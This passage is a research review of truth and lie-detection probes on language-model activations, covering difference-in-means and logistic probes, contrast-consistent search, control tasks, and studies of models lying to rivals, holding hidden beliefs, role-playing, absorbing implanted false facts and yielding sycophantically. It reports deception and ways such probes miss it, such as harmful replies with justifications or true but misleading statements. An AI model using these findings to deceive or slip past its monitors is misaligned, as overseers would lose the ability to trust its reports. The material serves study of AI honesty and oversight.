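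In another task, infants and networks watched a shape take efficient routes around obstacles, and both responded more when it later took a needless detour. But when the shape had taken detours from the start, with nothing in its way, the networks had larger errors when it later went straight than when it kept taking detours. Infants looked somewhat longer at the continued detour, but not reliably. The networks had apparently learned to predict that the shape would keep moving as it had before, which was enough to pass the first of these tasks. A researcher who ran only that task could have concluded that the networks expected agents to act efficiently.

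These were small networks trained on the benchmark's own simple videos, so we can infer little about current models from their failures. The infants' results are also an uncertain standard. In one task, a shape first needed a key to reach an object. When it no longer needed the key, infants on average looked equally long whether it fetched the key anyway or went straight to the object. But the 21 infants whose looking had fallen by half during the earlier trials looked longer when the shape fetched the key (7.1 seconds against 5.3), while the other 27 looked longer when it went straight to the object (10.0 against 8.8).

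The researchers divided the infants after seeing the data, so the difference may not replicate. If it does, a model that predicted the shape would skip the key would match the first group, contradict the second and differ from the average of all the infants.

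## Probes that read truth from a model's activations

A base model that predicts the goldfish myth might still represent it as false. Researchers test for this with truth probes, which are trained to separate true statements from false ones.

### Building a truth probe

The researcher starts with statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland". The researcher runs the model on each statement and records the model's activations at one layer and one token. Each statement becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The researcher then looks for a direction in that space with true statements toward one end and false ones toward the other. A new statement's position along this direction is its score.

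The choice of layer and token affects what the probe finds. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and copied in activations from the same sentence about Toronto, one position at a time. The model moved toward answering "TRUE" after some of the copies at the final punctuation mark, where it seems to store information about the whole statement. For a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, they therefore used activations from layer 15 at that mark. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by word, so that all statements ending in "China" were close together whether they were true or false.

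A logistic probe converts the score into a probability:

p(true) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations and θ is the direction. To compute θ · x, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching entry of θ and adds the results. The term b shifts the threshold, and σ maps the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ and b until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities.

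A difference-in-means probe needs no such training. Its direction runs from the average activations of the false statements, μ⁻, to those of the true statements, μ⁺:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and p(true) = σ(θ · x)

The researcher first subtracts the overall average from the activations, so b is unnecessary.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and four statements differed in truth and in how formally they were worded.

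| Statement | Activations | Difference-in-means score | p(true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.95 |
| True, casual | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.73 |
| False, formal | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0.27 |
| False, casual | (−1.5, −0.5) | −3 | 0.05 |

The averages are (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones, so the difference-in-means direction is (2, 0). Logistic regression tends toward (1, −1), because that direction leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Both probes classify all four statements correctly. But adding (2, 0) to the activations of the false formal statement gives those of the true formal one, while adding (1, −1) gives those of the true casual one, because the logistic direction captures wording as well as truth.

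Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate in the larger models they tested, but shifting activations along the difference-in-means direction usually changed the model's own true-or-false answers more.

### Statements with "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the first truth probes, a small neural network, on the activations of two language models. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject.

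Testing a probe on new topics is not enough to show that it detects truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that this probe failed to generalize in very basic ways, including to statements containing the word "not".

A probe that detected how strongly "Paris" and "France" are associated would be right about "Paris is in France" and wrong about "Paris is not in France". So would a probe that detected how probable a statement is according to the model. Marks and Tegmark report that the log probability a 70-billion-parameter model gave to statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth. When "not" was added to the same statements, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France the highest probability of any country.

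They therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites, which improved accuracy on other kinds of statement. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. As a check, they also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that stated no facts. Those probes did well on sets where likely statements were usually true but worse than chance on some sets where likely statements were usually false, so the truth probes had evidently detected more than likelihood.

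Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they accept that their probes might have detected what is commonly believed or easy to verify rather than what is true. As with surprisal, researchers would need cases like the goldfish myth to tell these apart.

Representing truth could plausibly help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and later developed a direction in its activations that separated true statements from false ones, which helped it predict the text that followed. However, a model could also improve its predictions by representing what kind of source the text comes from, and even a reliable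 source can make false statements.

### Contrast-consistent search

All of these probes depend on human labels, so they may learn what people think is true rather than what the model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace the labels with a logical constraint in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. If a yes-or-no question has a clear answer, exactly one of "yes" and "no" is right, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

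Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, to remove the effect of the word itself. It then trains a logistic probe to minimize

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

averaged over the questions. The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25.

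Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after adjusting for bias toward one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

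They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the model. Most models' answers stayed about as accurate, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that activations can contain correct answers that a model does not give.

But many features other than truth also give zero loss. For example, a probe could output "yes" whenever a question mentions an animal and "no" otherwise. It would give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for "Are cats reptiles?", and p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1 for "Is Paris in France?" Both answers are wrong, but the loss is zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions.

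The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested which probes training finds. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether movie reviews were positive, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

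In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The probes may have found the model's representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could also get this result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one in the proposed answer. These prompts can't rule out that low-level explanation, which is similar to the kind Heyes offered for infants' responses to false beliefs.

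The logical constraints in CCS's loss may not have contributed much. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS usually agreed with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most and ignores consistency. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the wording of the answer, but the next most prominent difference need not reflect what the model knows.

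Adding more rules of logic might exclude "Banana", but it probably wouldn't exclude other people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups or superstitious people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth.

### Did the probe learn the answer by itself?

Another worry is the one already raised about grammar, that a probe may just recognize individual words and learn the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe on these tags. Since there is no pattern to find, the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They then calculated

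selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe, which had a hidden layer, was no better at identifying parts of speech but far better at memorizing. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations represent parts of speech.

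*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task is always due to the probe, since the activations may contain the information the task needs. A control is also most useful when it preserves the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers kept this link between position and success by shuffling labels only among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes still did better with the real labels.

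Control tasks test whether a probe found something in the activations, but a probe that found a feature correlated with truth would also pass. For example, a probe that detected likelihood might classify 90% of simple statements about cities correctly and 50% of the same statements with random labels. The 40-point difference is its selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is therefore too generous when it states that high selectivity indicates a representation that genuinely encodes the target property.

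### Truth or the prescribed answer

Probes can also become ambiguous when researchers use them to catch lying. A natural approach is to train the probe on cases where the model tells the truth, then apply it where the model may be deceiving. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this training data may not be enough to define a truth probe.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the value of a secret flag, 0 or 1, and someone introduced as an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter from a code that changes on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting a particular letter.

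| Who asks | Flag | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the ally rows, the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those rows gets the same labels whether the researcher wants it to detect the true answer or the prescribed one.

Jayabahu scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example (here, a trial with a flag of 1) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking 1 and a perfectly reversed ranking 0. The main experiment used three training runs of Gemma-2-9B, in which the model learned to play the game through rewards and lied to rivals every time. The probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer when tested on rival trials.

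On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true one, so an AUROC of 0.006 for truth is an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned to hide the truth. When Jayabahu trained probes on both ally and rival trials, labeled with the true flag, they scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the activations still contained the information. These probes had about 700 training examples instead of 350, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

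Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag was. Their ally-trained probes were not reversed, scoring 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. The same kind of training data can therefore produce a probe that tracks the truth in one model and the prescribed answer in another, and the probe's accuracy on allies does not distinguish the two cases.

Retraining a probe for every condition makes the results more misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of its instructions. A single probe, trained once and used on every variant, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes retrained on each variant ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which makes it look as though some instructions reversed the model's representation. For one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

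In the main experiment, then, the ally-trained probe tracked the prescribed answer, or possibly the answer the model was about to give. The two differed only when the model made a mistake, which it almost never did. The probe trained on both kinds of trial tracked the flag, but it may have read a stored copy, because the prompt had stated the flag. Adding this probe's direction to the activations also barely changed what the model told rivals.

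Jayabahu partly addressed the copying problem with a version in which the model had to compute the flag by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial could not detect the flag in the first 16 layers but ranked the trials perfectly at deeper ones, which suggests that the model had computed the flag. None of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version. Training on both kinds of trial is also difficult in practice because it requires examples of lies that somebody has already caught.

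### Truth, likelihood or obedience

Role-play makes it harder to say what a truth probe should detect. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, a probe could reasonably track either the character's belief or the assistant's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the position it takes consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They count a response that contradicts this belief as a lie, even if the model is playing a character. They checked each default belief by asking the question five times, and dropped the question if the assistant's answer was factually wrong.

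The researchers collected 8,916 responses from three models to questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

At first, every lie followed a prompt that set up a character and every true answer followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could tell lies from true answers by the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both the lie and the true answer after the character prompt, which makes them much closer to a matched pair.

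Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- For likelihood, the prompt shows a game that rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- For a character's belief, the model plays someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- For obedience, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, and "[11]", which is wrong but obedient.

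A probe should score near 1 on all of these if it detects truth, and near 0 if it detects only the competing feature. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and includes eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
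| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| True statements after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
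| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes scored well when the prompts differed, but some did much worse when the prompt was the same. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33. When the researchers put the same pairs of answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, the probe scored 0.99, so the presence of text the model would not have written does not by itself explain the drop.

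On Llama, obedience misled every earlier probe except the "Are you being deceptive?" one, which passed only because it gave reversed results on several tests. But the results varied by model, and the probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt scored 0.03 for obedience on Llama and 0.99 on Gemma 3. So knowing a probe's training data is not enough to know what it tracks in a particular model.

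The researchers trained the new probe on simple true and false statements, as with several of the others, but also on questions that set truth against obedience. In one example, an instruction to answer "No" to everything came before "Does oxygen have the symbol O?", and the researchers labeled "Yes" as the honest answer. This training makes the probe's perfect score for obedience unsurprising. Its results on the characters are better evidence because its training included no role-play. Its scores on them averaged at least 0.90 in each of the three models. It did worst on the Harry Potter wizard, scoring 0.69 in Gemma 3 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

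There are probably other confounds that nobody has tested. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on likelihood, character's belief and obedience, but only 0.17 on the characters when the prompt was the same. None of the three tested features explains that failure.

The new probe does not depend on likelihood or obedience alone. But von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question the assistant got wrong, so truth and default belief always coincide in their data, and the results can't show which one the probe tracks. Distinguishing them would require questions on which the assistant is consistently and sincerely mistaken. On those questions, the probe's output would match the facts if it tracks truth and the assistant's answer if it tracks default belief.

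### Conflict or belief

Probes meant to detect deception rather than falsehood may depend on a conflict between what a model says and what it represents. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that such a probe would miss a model that does harm while representing it as good.

The study compares two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, that gave the same hostile reply to questions about losing weight. "The Liar" gave only the reply, while "the Fanatic" first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of these questions.

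One probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the unmodified model 33%. A second probe read the activations just before the final reply. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev replicated these findings in a second model, Gemma 3 4B.

So a probe can detect one model and miss another that behaves in nearly the same way. It is less clear that the Fanatic believed its justification. On the second probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Fanatic scored 10.05, which is far outside the range in which anyone had calibrated the probe, so the score doesn't clearly indicate honesty. In layers 10 to 15, the first probe also wrongly flagged the harmless unmodified model 83% of the time.

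The control results also count against belief as the explanation. When Haralambiev supplied a handwritten justification with the same meaning as the Fanatic's own, the second probe flagged the Fanatic every time. If the low detection rate had come from a belief that hostility protects people, changing the wording should not have removed it. Haralambiev attributes the result to the Fanatic's particular wording, which suggests that the probe was at least partly responding to features of the text.

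Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can detect harmful behavior whose trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The proof does not explain the experiment, because a search for words about weight would have predicted the trigger there quite well.

To test whether a probe detects harm or a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, a researcher could include harmless lies, such as false praise for a bad poem, and sincere harmful statements. A probe for conflict would flag only the lies, while a probe for harm would flag only the harmful statements. The researcher would need evidence from outside the probe that the model believes the harmful statements, because using the probe to show sincerity would make the argument circular.

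*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tried to supply such evidence with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. These beliefs showed up in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told models to lie, lie detectors had worked better on more capable models. On these 13 models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse, including the study's own "Did you lie?" probe. A judge that read the models' reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

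Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. For example, if a buyer asks whether a used car has engine trouble and the seller replies that the car started this morning, the reply may be true but misleading, and a truth probe should mark it as true.

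## How activations shift when a model is instructed, challenged or retrained

A truth probe's reading of a single statement is hard to interpret because many features of the statement can affect it. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the statement fixed and changing something else, for example by giving the model a different instruction, having the user object or training the model further. They then look for an activation shift, that is, a change in the activations or in a probe's reading of them.

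### What else changes with the condition

If r(s, c) is a probe's score for statement s in condition c, the shift is

shift = r(s, after) − r(s, before)

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones, and "The Earth is flat" scores 0.1 by itself but 0.5 after a long conversation in which the model has played a flat-earther. The model might now take the claim more seriously, but the score might also have risen because of other changes in the context. The conversation put the statement in a chat format, moved it thousands of tokens further into the text, and introduced a topic and a tone. All of these changes take the activations further from those of the short, plain sentences on which researchers usually train probes.

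An unrelated falsehood can serve as a control. If the value for "Spiders have six legs" rises from 0.1 to 0.4 after the same conversation, only 0.1 of the original shift is specific to the shape of the Earth. Subtracting the control's shift removes the effects of format, position and tone if they affect both statements equally, but it does not remove the effect of topic.

The table lists four explanations of a shift and a comparison that tests each.

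| Explanation | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed its mind | Challenge the claim, and set new tasks that depend on it | The model keeps the claim and reasons from it |
| The model represents another speaker's view | Have the model speak for the other side | The reading changes with the speaker |
| The model is complying with an instruction | Withdraw the instruction | The shift disappears |
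| The activations register a new format | Put unrelated statements in the same format | They shift too |

More than one explanation for a shift in activations can be true at once. For example, a model told to play a flat-earther is complying with an instruction and may also represent the character's view.

### Shifts from format alone

Putting a short question before a statement can change the direction a probe finds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained some probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and others on the same statements placed after "Is the following correct?" The question gives no information about Paris, yet for simple facts about cities the two sets of probes had almost perpendicular directions. Adding the question also changed the last token from a period to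 a colon, but the results were similar when both versions ended in a period.

Suppose a model has only two activations. Without the question, true statements are at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0). With the question, they are at (0, 2) and (0, −2). A probe that reads only the first activation separates them perfectly without the question but scores them all zero with it, so a researcher might conclude that the model no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones. A probe retrained with the question in place would separate them perfectly again, but the researcher would then be comparing readings from two different probes.

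When Poulis and colleagues applied the original probes to statements that followed the question, the actual loss was less complete, and accuracy on the simplest facts dropped sharply only in some layers. A probe can still work when the directions are perpendicular, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that the ordinary angle between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version of the angle that gave more weight to the directions along which activations vary most explained 98%.

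Adding a relevant passage also changes a model's true-false direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four small models to support or reject a claim, with or without such a passage. They measured the angle between the directions with and without the passage. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it.

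This could mean the models were revising what they represented as true. But the contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, and the size of the turn did not consistently predict how much the models' probabilities for "True" and "False" changed. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, likewise found that context often changed probes' readings even when it should have been irrelevant to a statement's truth.

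### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also try to change a model's mind deliberately and see which measures respond. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims in three ways:

- For prompting, they had another model write 20 instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and used the best one.
- For editing, they directly altered the parameters that link a subject to a fact.
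- For synthetic document training, they trained the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

The claims ranged from plausible news to a law of gravity based on the inverse cube of distance.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used a claim by giving it tasks that depended on the claim indirectly. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the model would keep the claim when challenged, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer with what it actually believed. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

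Editing performed poorly throughout. Prompting and document training both led the model to use most of the claims in related tasks. With both methods, truth probes trained on ordinary facts usually classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false, except for the most implausible claims. But when challenged, the prompted model often abandoned its claims, while the document-trained model kept most of them.

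The probe reading therefore reversed both for claims the model gave up easily and for claims it defended. Challenging the model distinguishes these cases better. The prompted model retreated, as one would expect if it had been complying with an instruction, whereas the document-trained model behaved more as if its belief had changed. But the document-trained model was inconsistent about the least plausible claims. It used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

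Slocum and colleagues then tested whether any direction could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on statements about 59 of these facts and used it to classify statements about the remaining one. The implanted truths were a control, because a probe that only detected recent training would have classified them as false too.

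The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. However, a probe's ability to separate a claim from ordinary truths does not show that the model disbelieves the claim. One probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

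In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to reproduce the effect of document training with a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 10,000 invented facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, and then prompted it with a new false fact in the same tag. On simple questions, 86% of the trained model's responses acted on the new fact without mentioning its source, compared with 9% of the original model's. However, when challenged, the trained model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

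To look for signs of disbelief, they translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted how often "false", "wrong" and similar words appeared. The original model's activations produced many such words when the tag contained a false fact, while the trained model's activations produced about as few as they did for a true one. Both models were processing the same responses, so a difference in wording does not explain this.

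But the same false statements produced a stronger signal of falsity in the trained model when they appeared without the tag. The model had apparently learned to treat anything in the tag as true, which is partly a response to format. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the tag in its reasoning or its answer. This raised some belief scores further, but they warn that training against a measure makes its results harder to trust.

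### Playing a historical figure

When a model playing Aristotle asserts that the Sun orbits the Earth, it may be speaking only for the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 personas from the past. They compared false statements that a persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Because both kinds are false, a probe that detects only truth should score them alike unless the role has changed what the model represents as true.

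The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of further training. Persona examples are 300 questions answered in character. Character training also teaches the model to prefer in-character answers and to describe itself as the character. The last row shows a model with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, leads to harmful behavior on other subjects. The shift is on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

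| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona examples | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful material | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Its shift was measured on statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, the categories that moved most, but its percentages cover a wider set of false statements.

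After training on persona examples, the model answered questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time, but the probe's readings of the persona's false beliefs barely changed. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim without dropping the character. These results fit a model that is playing a character better than one whose beliefs have changed.

The persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 after this training. The shift was 0.05, so they had scored about 0.38 beforehand, probably because they are more plausible than the average falsehood. Someone who measured only the trained model might mistake the 0.43 for partial belief produced by the role.

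Character training is harder to interpret. The model defended 62% of the false claims its persona would have believed but only 13.5% of the matched claims the persona would have rejected, so it had not simply learned to defend any claim. It was also 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts. The training may have changed what the model believes, or it may have taught the model to defend the character's opinions as part of staying in character.

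The probe results are inconclusive. Character training had rotated the truth direction considerably, so Sturgeon and colleagues used both the original, fixed probe and probes retrained on each trained model. Both kinds of probe showed the persona's false beliefs moving toward "true", but only the retrained probes showed modern facts moving toward "false".

Sturgeon and colleagues also took a probe trained on plain text and tested it on true and false statements in chat format. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 at layer 24 of the smaller Qwen 3 8B. But at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, the probe did no better than chance, so a researcher who read one of those layers could have concluded that the model had stopped distinguishing true from false when only the format had changed. The +0.124 for character training comes from layer 30, one of the layers where the probe failed. At layer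 56, the corresponding figure was +0.201.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A role can also develop gradually, without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a probe's readings from turn to turn in Gemma 3 27B. At each point they added a yes-or-no question, supplied each answer in turn and calculated

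margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

over all the questions. A negative margin means that the false answers scored higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues first had a user announce that it was "opposite day" and included two example questions with reversed answers. The margin for other science questions then became negative. Their probe had apparently learned to detect the prescribed answer, like the one Jayabahu trained only on allies. They therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to identify the true answer whatever the instruction.

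Even this probe's readings reversed in longer conversations. In one, a chatbot described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed roughly the same for basic science. Both sets of questions followed the same text in the same format, so length and format do not explain the difference. The model's answers changed much as the margin did, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

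Another conversation suggests that the model had not been persuaded. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side the model was speaking for. A change of mind would be unlikely to reverse with every speaker. The shifts also occurred when Gemma processed a conversation that a different model had written, and they were much weaker after stories that were clearly science fiction. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role. They tested only a few conversations, and the argument was about a question whose correct answer is disputed.

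### When a user objects

A user who objects to an answer takes the stance that it is wrong and also gives information about what the right answer might be. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two by asking Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and then varying the user's next message. The model's first answers were correct for 119 questions and incorrect for 81.

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
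|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer seems wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model readily adopted answers the user supplied, whether or not they were true. When the user disagreed without offering another answer, the model's answers became unstable, but it seldom corrected the wrong ones.

Tran also trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether its first answers were correct, and then kept the probe fixed. When Tran asked the model again and it gave another wrong answer, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.32 on questions left out of the probe's training. The model's stated confidence tended to fall. Tran concludes that in this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on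 new questions, and four other models did not reliably show a rise.

The rise may have a simpler cause. In 67 of the 81 cases, the model repeated its wrong answer word for word, and the score still rose by about 0.40. The only differences were that the answer came later in the conversation and that the model had already given it. Wrong answers also start with low scores, so anything in the second turn that made the probe less accurate would tend to move their scores toward the middle. Comparing them with correct answers that the model repeated would help distinguish these explanations. The scores of those correct answers should fall if the probe became less accurate, but not if it tracks whether the model sticks to its answer.

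When a model adopts a user's wrong answer, it may be trying to please the user or treating the answer as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this with four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic by keeping the wrong answer the same and changing who endorsed it. The models adopted it more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and the rate rose with the source's stated accuracy.

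They also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The models adopted the user's wrong answer about equally often in both conditions, which is evidence against a deliberate attempt to please. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreement, since a model that learned in training to agree with users might do so no matter who sees the answer. In both conditions, they told the models that their scores depended only on accuracy, which may have discouraged flattery.

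The distinction affects what counts as an error by a truth probe. In one of Ying and colleagues' tests, a model answered a question, then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues labeled the new answer a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected these lies with an AUROC of only about 0.55. But a model that had accepted the user's opinion as evidence would not be lying, and a truth probe that failed to mark its answer as false would not be making an error. Repeating the question under Shapira and colleagues' private-grader condition would identify cases in which the model switched only to please the user, and the probes could then be tested on those.

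## When two measures of the same belief disagree

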